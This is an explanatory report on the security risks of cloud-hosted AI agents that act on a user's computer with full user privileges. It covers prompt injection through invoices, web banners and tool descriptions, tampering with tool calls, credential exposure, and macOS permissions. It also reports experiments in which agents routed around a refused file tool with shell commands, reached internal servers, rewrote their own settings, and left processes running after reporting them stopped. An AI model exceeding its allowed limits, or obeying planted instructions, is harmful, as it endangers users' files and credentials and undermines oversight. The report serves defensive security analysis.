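# Security risks of cloud-hosted AI services that control a local computer with full user privileges

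## How does an AI service in the cloud control a computer on a desk?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. Several companies now offer agents that work on the customer's own computer, where they rename files, edit documents, run programs and fill in web forms. The most capable models need far more hardware than a personal computer has, so the model runs on the provider's servers. The user installs only a much smaller program, the client, which sends the model text and images from the user's computer and carries out the actions the model requests. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and many open-source assistants can work this way.

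The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, and other software performs the operation. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The client opens a connection to the provider's servers, much as a browser does to load a page, and the tool call comes back in the reply. A home router or office firewall that blocks incoming connections therefore does not stop the tool call. In ordinary use, nobody at the provider logs in to the user's machine.

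### The rights behind the client

When a program starts, the operating system creates a process, which is a running copy of the program with its own share of memory. Each process belongs to a user account, the identity a person signs in with. The operating system mainly uses that account to determine which files the process may open and which other programs it may start. A client that the user launches runs under the user's account.

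Most programs get the rights of the account they run under, whether or not their task needs them. Security researchers call this ambient authority. A program that renames invoices needs only the right to change file names in one folder, but it can usually open the user's other documents too. A word processor also has ambient authority, but its developers decided in advance what it would do with those rights. An agent's next action depends on the model's output, which depends on whatever the model has just read.

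*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. The paper describes such agents as long-lived processes that run "with the full privileges of the user who launches them". Every internal part, from the code that builds the request to the code that checks permissions, has the same rights, so nothing inside the agent stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

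### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a folder of forty invoices with names such as document-17.pdf and types "rename the invoices in this folder by supplier and date". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex CLI handles requests like this. Codex CLI is the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. With that design, the request would go through the following steps.

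1. On the user's machine, with the user's rights, the client puts together a request. It contains standing instructions for the model, a list of the tools the model may call, the current restrictions, any instructions the user has saved in files, the location of the folder, and the user's sentence. No invoice has left the machine yet. The folder's location has, and that often includes the user's name.

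2. On the provider's machine, with the provider's rights, a server arranges this material into a prompt and runs the model. The server has no account on the user's computer. The model's output is a tool call for the "shell" tool (a shell is the program that interprets typed commands), giving a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Here the command lists the files.

3. Back on the user's machine, the client checks its settings. They may let the command run at once or call for an approval prompt, a question the client puts to the user before it carries out an action. The client then starts a new process for the command. This process inherits the user's account, so the operating system treats the command much as if the user had typed it.

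4. The client adds the result, forty file names, to the conversation and uploads it.

5. The names give no clue to the supplier, so the model's next tool call is for the text of the files. The client reads them with the user's rights and uploads what it finds. At this point the suppliers, amounts and bank details reach the provider.

6. The model works out new names on the provider's servers and returns a command that applies them. The client runs it, and the files on the user's disk change. If the command fails, perhaps because two invoices would get the same name, the error message goes up and the model can try again.

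7. The model returns an ordinary message in place of a tool call. The client shows it to the user, and the loop stops.

One task can take many rounds; Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. As of January 2026, Codex uploaded the whole conversation again with every request, so the invoice text from step 5 would be sent again in step 6 and in every later round. If every round added the same amount of text, ten rounds would upload 55 times that amount (1 + 2 + … + 10). OpenAI chose this design partly to serve customers who have opted out of data storage, since the server doesn't have to store earlier requests if each new one is complete. Once a conversation passes a set length, the client replaces it with a condensed version.

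Some tool calls never reach the user's machine. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and one kind of code execution on its own servers, while the client must execute other tools. If the model looked up a supplier's full name on the web, the provider's server would run the search, and the client would still do the renaming.

### Text that acts as an instruction, and tools from outside

Step 5 brings in text that the user did not write. The model receives the user's sentence and the contents of an invoice in one long sequence. Codex gives each message in the sequence a role that indicates how much weight it should have. In descending priority, the roles are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". The model learns to apply these weights and can get them wrong. If somebody has written a sentence into an invoice that reads like an order to the agent, the model may follow it, and the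 client will then carry out the resulting tool calls with the user's rights. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in something the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained Claude to resist such commands and has added classifiers that scan screenshots and other tool results for suspicious text. It still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

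The list of tools in step 1 can also grow through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program, on the same machine or elsewhere, that offers operations such as looking up a customer in an accounting system. The client adds these operations to the list it uploads, and the model can then call them like any other tool.

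A sandbox is a restriction, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on what a running program can read, change, start or send with the rights it holds. Codex, for example, can let its commands write only in certain folders. But Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. In the invoice example, the command that renames the files could run inside a sandbox while an accounting tool on the same machine ran outside it with all the user's rights.

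### The main kinds of service

Coding agents that run from a terminal are the simplest example. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can access the files in the folder where the user starts it, files elsewhere with the user's permission, and "any command you could run". The commands matter most because a person can do nearly everything on most computers by command. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the user. Users can instead choose a manual mode, which asks before editing files or running commands.

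Desktop apps run the same loop in an ordinary window and often split the work between two environments. Researchers at Pluto Security read the logs, program code and disk image of the Mac version of Claude Cowork and found that it runs commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the agent needs a folder, the user approves it and the app makes it available inside the virtual machine. A command to rename files would then run in the virtual machine, and the new names would appear in the real folder. Control of the screen and the Chrome browser runs directly on the Mac. Users can also send tasks from a phone. The message passes through Anthropic's servers to the desktop app, which starts an agent even if nobody is at the computer.

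Agents that control a computer through its screen need no special access to the applications they operate. The client uploads a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a left click at given coordinates, and the client performs the action and takes a new screenshot. Anthropic's current tool offers 17 actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and pressing key combinations. The model can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, so the computer may take a few steps before the model receives a new screenshot.

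The same tool can run in an isolated environment or on the user's real desktop. Anthropic tells developers to use a sandboxed environment, and its sample version runs on a virtual display inside a container, which is a closed-off compartment for programs. In Cowork, the agent works on the user's real desktop, and Anthropic tells users in *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Cowork first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and finally the screen. The app asks for permission before the agent uses each application and blocks some, such as trading platforms, by default. However, a click on a link in an approved mail program can open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Screenshots also capture anything else visible on the screen, including private messages.

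A browser agent works on web pages and gets most of its power from the user's logins. Websites recognise a returning visitor by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back. Claude's Chrome extension opens its tabs in a separate, labelled group, but Pluto Security found that these tabs share a profile, and therefore cookies, with the user's own. A webmail site would treat the agent's clicks as the account holder's, whatever rights the user has on the computer.

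Some agents browse on a remote computer instead of the user's own. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, open websites on their own cloud computer, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI сообщила о более чем 100 млн платных пользователей ChatGPT* (2026). With permission, they can still sign in to the user's accounts using stored passwords, but a mistake on the cloud computer does not affect the files on the user's disk.

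Self-hosted assistants are programs that people set up and run themselves, often around the clock. The best known is OpenClaw, originally called Clawdbot. Its owner writes to it through a messaging service such as Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack, and it can answer messages, manage a calendar, run scripts and change files. To do so, it stores the credentials for every service it connects to, along with a long-term memory of past conversations.

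These categories overlap. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the terminal agent, can also open an application, click its buttons and take screenshots. Cowork combines nearly everything above except self-hosting.

### What "local" means

The word "local", which both OpenAI and fans of OpenClaw use, can mislead. OpenAI calls Codex CLI a local software agent because the client runs and acts on the user's machine, but by default the model runs elsewhere. OpenClaw contains no model. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Clawdbot, the AI agent taking the internet by storm* describes it as a gateway that passes messages to a model and uses the replies to decide which tools to run. Most users connect it to a cloud model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so that company receives their messages and instructions even though the assistant runs on the user's own hardware.

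The owner of a self-hosted assistant can run the model at home by choosing one that fits on a machine with a powerful graphics card, with some loss of speed and quality. Codex CLI can also connect to any server that supports the same interface. The text of the invoices could then stay in the house, but the client would have exactly the same rights. A planted sentence in an invoice could still mislead the model, and a bad command could still delete files.

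### How many people use them

No sound public count exists of people who let a cloud model act on their own computer, and the nearest figures come from OpenAI. Its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers, whom the company counts separately from software developers. In July, OpenAI reported 10 million users for Codex and its newer sibling ChatGPT Work together, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives a figure from OpenAI's developer conference of more than 35 million for the two by the end of September.

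The June figure covers only Codex, so the three figures do not form a single growth curve. OpenAI did not say how many of the 35 million users used a client that acts on their own machine. Because the total includes users of Codex's cloud version, 35 million is an upper limit on the number of local users of OpenAI's two products. It does not include users of Claude Code, Cowork and OpenClaw.

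## Who could abuse the access, and by what route?

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what each attacker can already do, and which parts of the system the defender assumes are secure. A defence based on it can be expected to work only against the attackers it lists. For an agent that acts on a personal computer, a useful threat model starts with what the user could lose.

### What is at stake

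An attacker can target the user's files, but credentials often matter more. These include passwords, the API keys that programs use in place of passwords, and the SSH keys that let one computer log in to another. The user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. Stolen browser cookies can similarly give an attacker access to the user's logged-in sessions.

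An attacker may also want the machine itself. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) lists the aims of an attacker against a coding agent: to damage the system, to steal or destroy data, to take lasting control, or to use the machine against third parties, for example to flood a website with traffic. An attacker who controls the computer can often also log in to the other systems it has access to, such as an employer's servers or a shared code library.

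### Five sources of harm

Outsiders can abuse the access if they control something the agent reads, such as a supplier's invoice, a web page or an email that the client uploads. They can also get in through the list of tools, which the client uploads with its first request. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques known as ATLAS, warns that the model may receive a longer description of a tool than the user sees. A hostile instruction in that description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

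Some of these outsiders can do harm without misleading the model. Joos and Pradel describe a tool that checks a proposed change to a program, as it claims to, but then silently deletes a system file. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, because the harm happens inside the tool. A software project's tests can hide malicious code in the same way, and coding agents routinely run tests.

*Outsiders can exploit flaws in the client*, either in the code that checks permissions and starts processes or in connections the client leaves open. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) covers cases of both kinds, including control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. The maker can usually fix such flaws with an update, which is not true of prompt injection. An attacker who already runs a program in the user's desktop session, even with only ordinary user rights, can also misdirect the agent.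 *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) examines how such a program can change the screen between the agent's screenshot and its click, so that the click lands on something else.

*Someone who takes over the user's cloud account, the provider's servers or the update channel could abuse the access.* A stolen login may be enough. In one common method, the attacker intercepts traffic between the victim and the real login page and copies the session token, the credential that keeps a user signed in. According to Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026), the attacker then needs no password and triggers no request for a second factor while the session lasts. That article is about Microsoft 365, but ATLAS has listed the theft of session cookies for AI services since June 2026. If a service lets people send tasks to their desktop from a phone, as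 Claude Cowork does, an attacker signed in as the user might be able to send them too.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how an attacker with one employee's account can get confidential material by asking the company's cloud-hosted agent to fetch it, without any software failing. A company agent may have wider access than the employee, whereas a desktop agent normally has only the user's own access.

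An attacker on the server side can change a tool call before it reaches the client, and this does not always require breaking into the provider. Many agents reach their model through a router, an intermediary that offers several companies' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so every prompt, reply and tool result is readable on the router. The agent cannot check whether a reply is the provider's own, so the client will carry out a tool call that someone has altered.

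If the client updates itself, whoever controls the update channel can run code on every computer that has the client, without going through the model. ATLAS lists a related technique, in which an attacker publishes a harmless AI component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious version. ATLAS rates this "Realized", its highest maturity grade, which means it has been used in real attacks.

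The provider itself could abuse the access without breaking in, because it receives what the client uploads, produces the tool calls and usually writes the client. Its staff could misuse that position, its management could change policy, and a government with legal power over the company could compel it to act. The provider could keep and read uploads, send one customer a tool call unrelated to the task, or ship a client with an undisclosed access path.

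Makers of ordinary software have some of this power, but to change what a program does they normally have to change the copy on the user's disk, where researchers can examine it. An AI provider could change the model's output for a single customer while that customer's client software stayed identical to everyone else's. The client's log might record the unusual tool call, but someone would have to check it. This risk follows from the design of the services and is not evidence that any provider has done this.

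*The model's own mistakes.* A mistaken tool call, like a hostile one, starts on the provider's servers, but nobody intends the harm. The model may misread the request, invent a fact or go further than the user wanted. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, one of which could run any command. The task needed only the file-reading and file-writing tools, yet the agent used the command tool in four of ten runs. Using a stronger tool than necessary does no damage in itself, but it lets the next error do more damage.

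One incident can involve several of these sources. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner tells it to export the full session history, and the agent has broad permission to upload files and doesn't have to ask the user first. If the model adopts the banner's instruction as its goal, the cause is the attacker's text. If the agent keeps its original goal but its loose permissions allow the export, the paper treats the permissions as the main cause. If the agent exports extra files without any clear steering because it read the task too broadly, the cause is its own overreach. Each case needs a different remedy, even though the user loses the same data.

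### The comparison with remote-support software

IT departments have long used remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools, which let a technician in one place control a computer in another. Their main parts resemble those of a cloud-hosted agent. A client on the machine acts with an account's rights, a server elsewhere passes on the commands, and a distant operator decides what to do.

Criminals used legitimate remote monitoring and management (RMM) software in 45% of the incidents on computers and other devices that the security company Huntress recorded in the first quarter of 2026, Help Net Security reports. An intruder who installs such a tool can return at will and run commands, and the activity looks like routine administration. An intruder's use of an AI agent would be just as hard to spot, because the agent normally runs commands and opens files.

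An attacker who gains access to one control point can reach many computers. In November 2026, criminals got past the login checks of ScreenConnect, a popular remote-support product, through a vulnerability in a legitimate extension, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Hackers Deploy Malware in Fresh ScreenConnect Campaign*. Huntress counted at least 288 affected computers at 48 organisations, with about a third of them hit in the first ten minutes, according to *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, a blog post by Splashtop, a competing vendor. The commands ran under SYSTEM, a Windows account with even wider rights than an ordinary administrator's. ConnectWise, the maker of ScreenConnect, said early on that it had found no break-in to its own infrastructure and no vulnerability in ScreenConnect itself; the flaw in the extension was enough to let the attackers in. An agent's MCP servers are similar add-ons,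 and a provider's servers are connected to far more computers than any support console.

The main difference from human technical support is that a language model operates the computer. A support technician who opens a customer's document and reads "send the password file to this address" can tell that the instruction didn't come from the customer, although confidence tricksters do fool technicians. A language model lacks even this basic separation, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers learned to stop it by sending the program's own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A model has no such division because it receives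 everything in one sequence.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into using them. Most confused deputies can be fixed, but David C doubts that this one ever fully can be. Even with providers' training and filters, it is sensible for designers to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input might be able to do whatever its tools allow.

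The ScreenConnect attackers tried something similar against human operators. Their malware included code designed to spread from an infected computer to the computer of a technician who connected to it, using a flaw in file transfer. ConnectWise had fixed the flaw in September, two months before the attack, and Huntress had not seen the malware successfully spread this way. When the operator is a model, the equivalent is a hostile document that takes control of the agent reading it, and no update permanently prevents that.

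Investigators also cannot treat a missing login as a sign that someone has abused an agent. In the ScreenConnect case, Huntress saw commands arrive with no matching technician login, which helped lead it to the extension. An agent works inside the user's existing sessions without signing in again, so the logs of the services it uses cannot separate its actions from the user's, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) points out. A bank or webmail company may see only activity from the customer's account that the customer later denies.

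### What published threat models leave out

Chen and colleagues' framework, published in May 2026, covers agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones. Its basic attacker may control any combination of screen content, retrieved content and tool outputs, including web pages, search results, the clipboard and messages from other agents. An attacker active during training may also influence the data or reward signals the model learns from. The framework is meant to protect the correct execution of tasks, confidential data, and the limits on the agent's authority over files, credentials, tools and networks.

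The paper places trust boundaries between the user's own words and content the agent encounters during a task, between trusted channels and outside tools, and between single-task memory and persistent memory. It places none between the user's computer and the provider. It discusses what an agent sends to the model and what outside tools record, but only as a privacy question. It considers that an honest provider might collect too much data, but not that a dishonest one might send commands to the computer.

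Joos and Pradel explicitly assume that the agent software comes from a trusted vendor and works as intended, and that the model provider does not misuse the data it receives. Goel assumes that attackers cannot alter the agent's code or the infrastructure, but this does not rule out a hijacked user account, which the company-agent scenario includes. In *Secure-CUA* (2026), the trusted parts include the model's parameters and the software that runs the agent, although the model may still make wrong decisions. Some researchers treat the model as wholly untrusted, as in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), but there too the attacker is an outsider who supplies text.

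Since March 2026, ATLAS has listed the local AI agent as a way of compromising a whole machine. Under the definition repeated in MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, an adversary who takes control of the agent's behaviour gains the agent's level of access. ATLAS grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized". The catalogue describes adversaries, so it doesn't cover a model's honest mistakes. Its "Initial Access" tactic doesn't fit the provider of a cloud-hosted agent, because it concerns someone still trying to get into the system and the provider is already connected. The nearest coverage of the provider is a line in MITRE's OpenClaw study about assistants that rely on an outside model without checking how its maker trained it.

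| Source of harm | Chen and colleagues | Joos and Pradel | Goel | MITRE (ATLAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who control what the agent reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders who exploit the client | Partly (weak isolation, timing) | No | No | Yes |
| Takeover of account, servers or updates | Partly (training data) | No | Account only | Accounts and updates |
| The provider | Privacy only | Trusted | No | No |
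| The model's mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Surveys of the field also leave out the model provider as a possible attacker. *SoK* (2026) includes poisoned plugins and outside services that an attacker has taken over. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the parties with a stake in an agent's security, from tool makers to the people whose data it handles, but not the provider. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), a study of altered tool calls, examines an intermediary that changes the model's reply while the record still looks plausible to the developer. It expressly excludes a provider that controls the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It proposes that the provider sign its replies, which would expose a dishonest intermediary but wouldn't stop a dishonest provider from signing a malicious reply.

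A few works count the provider or the server operator as a possible attacker. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for large groups of cooperating agents, considers hidden triggers in a provider's model, which could make every agent on that model fail at once, including those meant to check the others. It proposes using models from several providers, which doesn't help someone whose desktop agent uses one provider's model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes a hostile cloud operator and requires each component to prove its integrity before it can influence the agent. But it protects agents that run in the cloud from the cloud's owner, whereas the owner of a desktop computer needs protection from the cloud service that controls it.

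There is a fair case for trusting the provider, since every threat model has to trust something, people already trust the makers of their operating systems, who could do at least as much harm, and providers have a lot of business to lose. But an operating system's maker does not normally receive the contents of a user's invoices and reply with commands to run, and the risk of losing business may not deter an employee or a court. Trust in the provider matters most for defences that use a second model as a guard. Joos and Pradel's system, for example, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's operations are necessary and safe. If the same provider supplied both models, a hostile provider would control the guard as well as the agent.

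## What can the agent reach when it runs as the user?

User accounts come from computers that many people shared. They protected each person's files from other users and protected the system from all of them. There were few barriers inside an account, because users chose which programs to start and would have found it a nuisance if an editor asked before opening each file. Most desktop software has ambient authority because of that arrangement. On a computer with one owner, nearly everything of value is in the same account.

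The operating system's permission model assumes that a program does what its user wants, or at least what its developers wrote, and an agent may do neither. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the phrase to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whichever document or MCP tool description the agent retrieved last. The operating system cannot tell their requests apart because both come from the same account.

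Hardy favoured capabilities, each of which names one object and carries the right to use it. A renaming program would get access to the invoice folder and nothing else. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly proposes that a coding agent's permissions come from its task, so an agent told to fix a failing test could not also change the system that builds and releases the software.

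### What ordinary rights already cover

A client with the user's rights can open, change and delete any document that the user can. If a document's folder synchronises with a cloud service, a deletion usually spreads to the user's other devices.

Many credentials are ordinary files too. SSH keys are normally in a hidden folder in the user's home folder, and many programs keep API keys in plain settings files. Browsers store cookies in a profile folder that belongs to the user. They usually encrypt the cookies, which makes a stolen copy harder to use, but an agent that operates the browser doesn't need a copy. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) also lists local code repositories and access to internal services among the things a desktop commonly exposes. Any command that runs on an office computer can contact servers that the firewall hides from the internet.

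Environment variables are named text values that a process receives when it starts and, by default, passes on to every process it starts. Developers often store API keys and cloud credentials in them to keep these secrets out of a program's code. A coding agent started from a session that contains the keys receives them, and so does each command it runs. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent follows an instruction in a project's documentation and runs a command that sends the keys to an attacker without exploiting any vulnerability. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* attributes the leak to clients that don't remove anything from the environment before starting a command.

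Programs in the same account also have little protection from each other. One can normally end another, including a backup program. On Linux it can usually read another process's environment variables as well, so a key stored there may be exposed even if the agent started without it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) confirmed this under three terminal agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Asked to read such a key, the model printed it every time under Codex CLI and in four of five runs under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it always masked the key before printing it, but the client had not blocked the read.

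An ordinary account can also set programs to start at login without an administrator's approval, so one bad command can install a program that runs at every login, even after the user has closed the agent. Instructions to the agent can persist in a similar way, because agents load instruction and memory files at the start of each session. Li and colleagues found that under all three clients, a note an agent wrote to such a file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user's general file loaded in every project. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the session's transcript, where the client had already saved it.

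According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an unrestricted shell command can use the network, read secrets, install software packages and rewrite a project's recorded history, all with the user's privileges. Under a standard account, a program needs elevation to reach the system's own files or other people's private ones.

### What macOS permissions add and leave open

On a Mac, Apple's Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) privacy controls apply on top of the account's rights. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), an explainer from the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, distinguishes them from file permissions. File permissions stay with the file and apply equally to every program, while privacy settings belong to an app. The protected locations include the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, other cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine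 backups. If a process tries to save a file there without access, macOS should ask the user first. Privacy settings can only narrow a program's access, because they can't open a file that file permissions block.

The broader permissions matter most for agents. Apple's *App privacy access settings* defines them roughly as follows.

| Permission | What it allows an app to do |
|---|---|
| Files & Folders | Open files in particular locations |
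| Full Disk Access | Open all files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings |
| Accessibility | Run scripts and system commands to control the Mac |
| Automation | Access and control other apps |
| Input Monitoring | Follow the mouse or trackpad and what the user types |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Record the screen and sound |

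An agent that works through the screen needs to capture it and send clicks, so it generally asks for screen recording and Accessibility permissions. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that Accessibility also gives an app access to the user's contacts, calendar and other information. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* says that App Store apps must run in a sandbox, which prevents assistive apps from using the accessibility functions and prevents all apps from sending commands to arbitrary other apps. An agent that operates the user's other programs in these ways therefore has to come from outside the App Store.

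The widest of several gaps in the permissions is that macOS grants them to an app, not to a task. When a command has no window of its own, macOS uses the privacy settings of the app responsible for it, so commands run in Terminal get Terminal's settings. Someone who once gave Terminal Full Disk Access, perhaps for a backup script, has also given it to any agent they start there and to the commands that agent runs.

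The list of protected places is also short, and it does not include the hidden folder that normally holds SSH keys. macOS 27 (Golden Gate) added protection for the data of some apps, but only those on a fixed list that Apple built in. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a blog post, reports that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. macOS 27 also stops apps with Full Disk Access from editing the database that stores the user's privacy choices.

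The settings screen can also be misleading. In April 2026 The Eclectic Light Company described how an app could read a protected folder while the settings showed its access as denied. One reason is that macOS treats choosing a file in the Open dialog as permission but does not record that permission in the settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) found that some consents appear to last indefinitely because users have no switch to withdraw them.

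In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., noticed that the Mac app for Meta's agent Muse could read his messages, although he thought he had refused. Meta replied that the feature is opt-in and that Aten must have allowed it, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. Apple warned in October that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. According to International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, when an app tried to read a protected file and failed, macOS added it to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, and the developer only had to direct the user to the switch.

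The second test version of macOS 27.3, from November 2026, has a much blunter approval screen, which warns that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data from" the app. The update also replaces the Device Control and Data Access setting with two new ones. In macOS 27.2, that single setting lets an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that one of the new settings, System & App Protection Override, lets users choose which apps an automation tool may control, such as Mail but not Messages. Users can also require the tool to ask every time, and a menu-bar indicator appears while one app controls another.

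Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) notes that early testers wanted to hide the indicator. Apple's permission changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it. Even an agent limited to Mail can read all the mail there and send it to the provider.

### How much of this reach does a task need?

Huang and colleagues compared the number of files and system calls a computer offers with the number typical tasks use. System calls are requests from a program to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start a process. An agent called Agent S3 and a person working by hand did the same tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 jobs in browsers, office programs, media players and developer tools.

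The bare machine exposed more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and opened orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. The person and the agent both stayed within these subsets.

The figures alone don't show that agents are unusually dangerous, since most software uses only a small part of the computer it runs on. They also count a font file the same as a private key. But unlike most software, an agent with shell access can reach any of the unused files with its next tool call. Huang and colleagues point out that a browser or editing task rarely needs SSH keys, cloud credentials, shell history or unrelated projects.

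The researchers' system, TClone, records which files and system calls an application uses while a person operates it, then limits an agent using that application to the same list. The agent doesn't write the list, so a misled agent cannot widen it. The recordings are incomplete, however, because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people don't use directly. Installing software and changing system settings need such irregular access that the researchers leave those tasks to separate rules.

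TClone also lets the agent work in a copy of the running desktop, including open windows and programs. The user can then adopt the copy or discard it. Copying was up to 4.9 times faster than cloning a virtual machine. Discarding the copy undoes damage to local files, but not an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made.

### Limits inside the agent

Many clients try to keep the agent within one folder or away from certain addresses. Li and colleagues examined whether such limits hold by treating the agent like an operating system, because it also starts processes, manages files, loads extensions and saves its state. "Ring 0" in the paper's title is a processor's most privileged mode, which the core of the operating system uses. The term is a comparison, as these agents run with the user's rights, well below the real ring 0. However, the agent has no less privileged level inside it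 for untrusted material.

The researchers looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks in agents' documentation and code and in published research. Eleven had a full counterpart. Another 26 had a weaker one, which relied on the model following instructions or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. Fourteen worked differently enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied. The remaining 65 were missing, including separate privilege levels, limits on memory and disk use, and a way to undo a group of changes together.

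The total of 65 is a poor measure of danger because a missing crash report counts as much as a missing privilege boundary, and the operating system still enforces its own rules. Also, 84 of the 116 verdicts rest only on the researchers' analysis. They estimate that at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if testing changed those verdicts as often as it changed the ones they tested. That estimate is rough because they chose which mechanisms to test instead of sampling at random.

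Their thirteen experiments covered 25 mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to weak. Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs a script issued the tool calls, which showed what the client would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol decided what to do. Using one model for all three clients made their code easier to compare, but Claude Code was not running on Claude, so the model's choices there are weak evidence of what Anthropic's customers would see.

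The researchers ran each real-model test five times, so even a result that appeared in all five runs is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. They ran the clients without their interactive windows, and several of the results below appeared only in "bypass" mode, which skips the client's usual permission checks.

In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write the same file. When told to write there, the real model used the shell to do it in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. This was not an escape, because the model was following its instructions, but it shows that the refusal did not keep the agent inside the project folder. Claude Code and Codex CLI had no such check on their file tools in bypass mode. In their stricter modes, Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's operating-system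 sandbox did stop such writes.

Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in page-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address was internal, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three clients. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one, while Claude Code's agent never tried.

These checks fail because each is written into the code of a single tool. A limit that the operating system enforces on the process would apply to the file tool, the shell and any program the shell starts. Li and colleagues use a standard that James Anderson set out for the US Air Force in 1972, which requires a security check to cover every access, resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to stay in one folder meets none of these conditions, because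 the model may ignore it, hostile text may override it, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will do.

**The agent's own settings.** In bypass mode, all three agents could rewrite their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode that accepts edits automatically. The experiment did not test whether the clients would apply the new settings.

**Sub-agents.** An agent can start further agents to work on parts of a task. In all 45 runs, across three clients and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. A sub-agent that only summarises a web page therefore gets the same reach as the agent that reads the user's private files. Clients could give sub-agents that handle untrusted text fewer rights, but these three did not do so by default. Under Codex CLI, a sub-agent could also label its report with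 a false sender's name that looked the same as a real one. The researchers did not measure whether this changed the parent's behaviour.

When Claude Code's agent stopped a background task, the client reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the command, not the command itself. Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly, and Gemini CLI gave its agent no tool for stopping them. A process that survives keeps the user's rights. If it was uploading a folder, the upload would continue after the client reported it stopped, and the user would have to find the process in the operating system's process list.

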